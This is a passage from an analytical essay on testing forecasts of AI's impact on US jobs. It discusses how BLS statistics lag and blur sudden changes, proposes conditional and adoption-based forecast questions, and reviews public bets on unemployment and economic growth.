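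The economists' own forecasts can replace the invented likelihoods in this calculation. Their 80% range for labour force participation in 2030 is 56.9% to 65.2%, or 53.1% to 64.4% assuming rapid AI progress. If both forecasts follow a normal curve, a participation rate of 60% would lower the chance of rapid progress from 14% to about 10%. A rate of 56% would raise it only to about 28%, because the two ranges overlap so much.

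### Why the official figures blur

Because BLS pools three years of survey rounds into each estimate, the OEWS is slow to show sudden changes and makes them look gradual. Suppose employment in an occupation stays at 100,000 until the autumn of 2027, then drops by 30% just before the November round. If all six rounds count equally, the OEWS would show 90,000 for May 2028, 80,000 for May 2029 and the full fall to 70,000 only for May 2030, a figure BLS would publish in 2031.

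Pooling can also make an old decline look current. The estimates for May 2025 and May 2026 share four of their six rounds. The newer one replaces the rounds from November 2022 and May 2023 with those from November 2025 and May 2026. So if clerical employment fell until 2025 and then stabilised, the next release would still show a fall. This weakens Levanon's prediction that clerical losses will deepen with each release, since it could hold at first without any new job losses. Estimates three years apart share no rounds, so comparing May 2026 with May 2029 would be cleaner.

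The official job categories will probably change before many forecasts come due. The government plans its next revision of the occupational classification for 2028. After the 2018 revision, the OEWS mixed old and new categories for two years and did not fully switch to the new ones until the May 2021 figures. On the same timetable, the new categories would start to appear around May 2029 and replace the old ones by May 2031. The 2018 revision already prevented Levanon from comparing the recent growth of computing occupations with the years before the pandemic, because it renumbered and split them.

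Workers can also move between categories without changing jobs. Suppose there are 100,000 programmers and 1.6 million software developers, and employers retitle 10,000 of the programmers as developers. The number of programmers then falls by 10% and the number of developers grows by 0.6%. That looks like the pattern Levanon attributes to technology, in which the more codifiable job shrinks while the other grows. He acknowledges that relabelling explains part of the decline in programmers.

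An early fall in employment may also be larger than the lasting one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation. Its estimates across 84 industries are negative for incumbents and positive for later entrants, which fits the argument, but neither estimate is large compared with its standard error. If the argument is right, a large fall in 2028 could partly reverse by 2032, so a forecast needs to specify which year it covers.

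About 90% of sampled households took part in the government's Current Population Survey (CPS) in the early 2010s, but fewer than 70% did by 2025, which raises the random error by about 15%. The error would be larger, and harder to measure, if people who had recently lost a job were less likely to respond than others. BLS also collected no household data for October 2025 because of the government shutdown, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month.

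### Ways to sharpen the tests

Conditional questions can separate the effect of AI on jobs from the effect of a recession. Metaculus asks what employment will be if the economy grows, so a forecaster who expects AI to cut jobs can say so without predicting whether there will be a recession. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends such questions because a government can't tell from a bare probability whether its own choices would change the outcome. But conditional questions attract fewer forecasters. In June, 38 people had forecast total employment in 2030 and 26 had forecast it assuming growth. The conditional forecast also can't be scored if the economy shrinks.

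It would help to ask forecasters for two forecasts, one if a condition is met and one if it isn't, and to choose a condition that is certain to resolve soon. For example, they could estimate customer service employment in May 2030 if more than 30% of workers use AI every day by the end of 2027, and again if 30% or fewer do. One of the two forecasts can always be checked against the outcome, though the difference between them still wouldn't be a clean measure of AI's effect.

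Comparing paired occupations removes shocks that hit both. Levanon's best evidence compares programmers with developers and clerks with managers in the same industries. The method also removes any effect of AI that both occupations share, so it can't detect a general loss of office jobs. Relabelling can also distort the comparison, but adding the two occupations together is a simple check. If the total is stable and only the split has changed, employers may just have changed the titles.

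Payroll records arrive much faster than the OEWS. According to Fortune, the Canaries dashboard follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations in near-real time. In July 2026 it showed the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year. But the records cover only ADP's customers, ADP could stop publishing them, and the estimated size of the effect has already changed with the method. A sensible forecast would use payrolls as an early reading and an official series to settle the outcome.

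### What if the effect comes late and suddenly?

The strongest objection to testing these forecasts with data from 2027 is that AI may have very little effect on jobs until it can do nearly everything a job requires, and then a sudden, large one. Two forecasters quoted by Metaculus give reasons to expect this. One thinks many jobs will survive until 2030 because they still need a person for some of the work, but that AI will have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh this. The other expects companies built around AI to take several years to displace existing ones. In both accounts, employment data would show little change in 2027 even if a large disruption were coming.

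Korinek and colleagues present scenarios that diverge mostly after 2027, and they write that today's muted data fit either a modest change or the very beginning of an extreme one. Transformer reaches a similar conclusion.

Someone who takes this view should give a fall of less than 15% in customer service employment by 2028 about a 70% chance, even if AI progress is rapid. That is about the same chance as in the other two scenarios, so by Bayes' rule a fall that small would leave the chance of rapid progress at 14%. The view is coherent, but a forecaster who holds it can't also treat an early collapse as full vindication. If 70% goes to a small fall and 20% to a fall of 15% to 20%, at most 10% is left for a fall of 25% or more. A collapse of that size by 2028 would then raise the chance of rapid progress to about 23%, compared with 48% in the earlier estimate.

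Anyone who expects AI to affect jobs late and suddenly therefore needs to name something else that would happen first. Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities improve, how fast firms adopt it and how much more productive it makes them.

AI's abilities have grown faster than most forecasters expected, but this doesn't show which side is right. People who see AI as a normal technology expect slow adoption, so further progress on tests wouldn't surprise them.

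**Adoption.** The scenarios differ much earlier in how much work AI does than in how many people have jobs. If AI's share of work grows at a constant rate from the 1.4% estimated for mid-2026, it doubles about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 in the substantial one and every nine or ten in the extreme one. By the end of 2027, when employment would have hardly changed, AI would be doing 2.2%, 3.5% or 5.2% of all work.

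Nobody directly measures the share of work that AI does. Korinek and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the share of work that AI affects (14%, according to records of Claude use) by the share of cases in which people use AI for such work (10%). They chose the 10% by judgement after looking at a Census Bureau survey. In late 2025, according to the survey, 18% of firms used AI, these firms had 32% of employment, and workers used generative AI for their own tasks at 23% of firms. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks and only part of the time. Their choice is reasonable, but 20% would be too, and it would mean that AI already does 2.8% of all work, a level that the modest scenario doesn't reach until late 2028. An adoption forecast therefore has to specify the formula for this share as well as the threshold.

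Metaculus reports that 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026. In June, its forecasters' median for 2030 was 52%, which would require a rise of about nine points a year. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) put daily use at 16% in the third quarter, slightly behind that pace, though a few months of data are weak evidence. A reading below 20% in mid-2027 would be a clearer sign that the forecast is too high. But daily use doesn't measure how much work each person hands over to AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs twenty AI agents all day. Some people also don't realise that the software they use at work contains AI.

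**Productivity.** Earlier technologies with as many uses as AI, such as electricity and the computer, eventually sped up productivity growth, according to an EIG (2026) essay. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and said that the country was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". He added that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth (Fortune, 2026). Growth then slowed to 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, about its long-run average. Someone who expects AI's effects to come late could reply that faster productivity growth will come late too. Many of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey noted that decades can pass between the arrival of a technology with this many uses and a visible gain in productivity.

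In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) also suggests that governments watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, alongside unemployment. But it uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger for new policies, with one set of measures at about 5% and a stronger one at about 10%. If the effect on jobs is sudden, unemployment would reach those levels only after the damage had begun. Anthropic also asks AI companies and other firms to report how they use AI and what happens to their workforce. Those reports would be more useful as an early warning, but Anthropic sets no threshold for alarm.

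Of all these signs, adoption comes closest to meeting the sceptics' demand. A believer in the extreme scenario could commit to a forecast such as "AI will do at least 4% of all work by December 2027, calculated with Korinek and colleagues' formula and the 2026 method of converting Census figures." If the share were still 2% then, it would have to double about every six months to reach 30% by January 2030. That is possible, but the forecaster would have to explain why adoption was about to speed up so much. Economists have little experience judging such explanations. As *Position* (2026) points out, researchers have done little to evaluate their methods for predicting AI's effects on jobs under changing conditions.

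### Who has put money on it?

Few people have bet on AI and employment. The clearest example is a bet that Vasco Grilo, who thinks of AI as a normal technology, made with the superforecaster David Manheim in May 2025 (Grilo, 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). If the monthly US unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027, Grilo gives $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim gives $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. At those odds, Manheim breaks even if the chance of such high unemployment is one in three, and he said the bet was close to fair by his own estimate.

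Manheim is likely to lose. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. If it rose steadily from there, it would have to pass 11% by December 2027 for that year's average to exceed 8%. The bet is also a weak test of AI's effect. Manheim expected high unemployment partly because he thought powerful AI might arrive soon, but he was also pessimistic about US economic policy and expected a recession. One commenter objected that people who bet at odds they consider fair reveal less about their disagreement than people who bet only at odds they consider very favourable.

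When a reader asked what would happen without reliable data, Grilo said the two had not discussed what to do if the rate stopped being available. Manheim later suggested choosing an arbiter or calling the bet off if the government stopped collecting or reporting the figures. Grilo offered another commenter, Thomas Kwa, a similar bet on unemployment in 2029, with stakes of $10,000 against $5,000. Kwa declined, saying he had no strong view on unemployment.

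In February 2026 the writer Fredrik deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander, a contributor to *AI 2027*, a $5,000 bet that the economy would remain "normal" for three years, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. Alexander proposed ten years instead, and they had not agreed on terms, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026).

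DeBoer would have had to be right about all seventeen of his conditions on 14 February 2029. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, reproduces the full list, which includes these on jobs and pay:

- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- At least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 are in the labour force.
- No single BLS occupational category has lost half or more of its jobs.
- Employment in professional and business services has not fallen by more than 35%.
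- Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has not fallen by more than 45%.
- The median wage in computer and mathematical occupations has not fallen by more than 60% in real terms.

The occupation condition is the weakest of deBoer's seventeen. The economist Arnold Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning but thought he had been rash to include it, since a tiny category could easily halve. Kling also expects, in *AI and the Economy*, that many or all of the benchmarks will fall within six to eight years. On Manifold's play-money market *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, the occupation condition stood at 71% in April 2026, while many of the others were near 90%. If all seventeen were independent, with sixteen at 90% and one at 71%, deBoer's chance of winning would be only 13%. They aren't independent, because an economy that meets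 one condition will probably meet most of the others, so his chance was somewhere between 13% and 71%.

The condition also can't be checked on the date he chose. If BLS keeps to its usual schedule, the latest OEWS figures available in February 2029 will be for May 2027 and will include survey responses from as far back as November 2024.

The bet's employment terms are too generous to deBoer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9% in January 2030 and cognitive employment has fallen by about a fifth. Neither figure would break his limits, even though the scenario ends almost a year after his deadline. DeBoer could also collect the $5,000 even if Amodei is right about unemployment of 10% to 18%. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer said he had found it hard to set limits that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't break, since unemployment had reached about 15% during the pandemic.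 Comparing exposed and unexposed occupations would have solved that problem better than setting a very high limit.

Bets on productivity and growth are more common. Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity in US private business outside farming will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from early 2020 to the end of 2029, according to Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*. The stake is $400, and Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that the bet was more about reputation than money. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that AI will not change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky could win $5,000, according to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

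An August 2026 bet on economic growth has the best-drafted terms. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Ben Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. The odds imply a 20% chance that this happens.

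Several of its clauses would work just as well for a bet on jobs. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms name the exact data series and the release that decides a close call, and later revisions can't reopen the bet. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide. The terms also define "per capita" as per human being, in case official statistics start counting AI systems in the population.

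The bet would also separate Anthropic's extreme scenario from the other two. In that scenario, output grows by 15.4% on a logarithmic scale in the year to January 2030 (16.6% in ordinary terms, or about 16% per person), so MacAskill's side would win when the government published its figures for early 2030. In the substantial scenario, growth is 5.4% at that point, and Moll and Ho would still be ahead.
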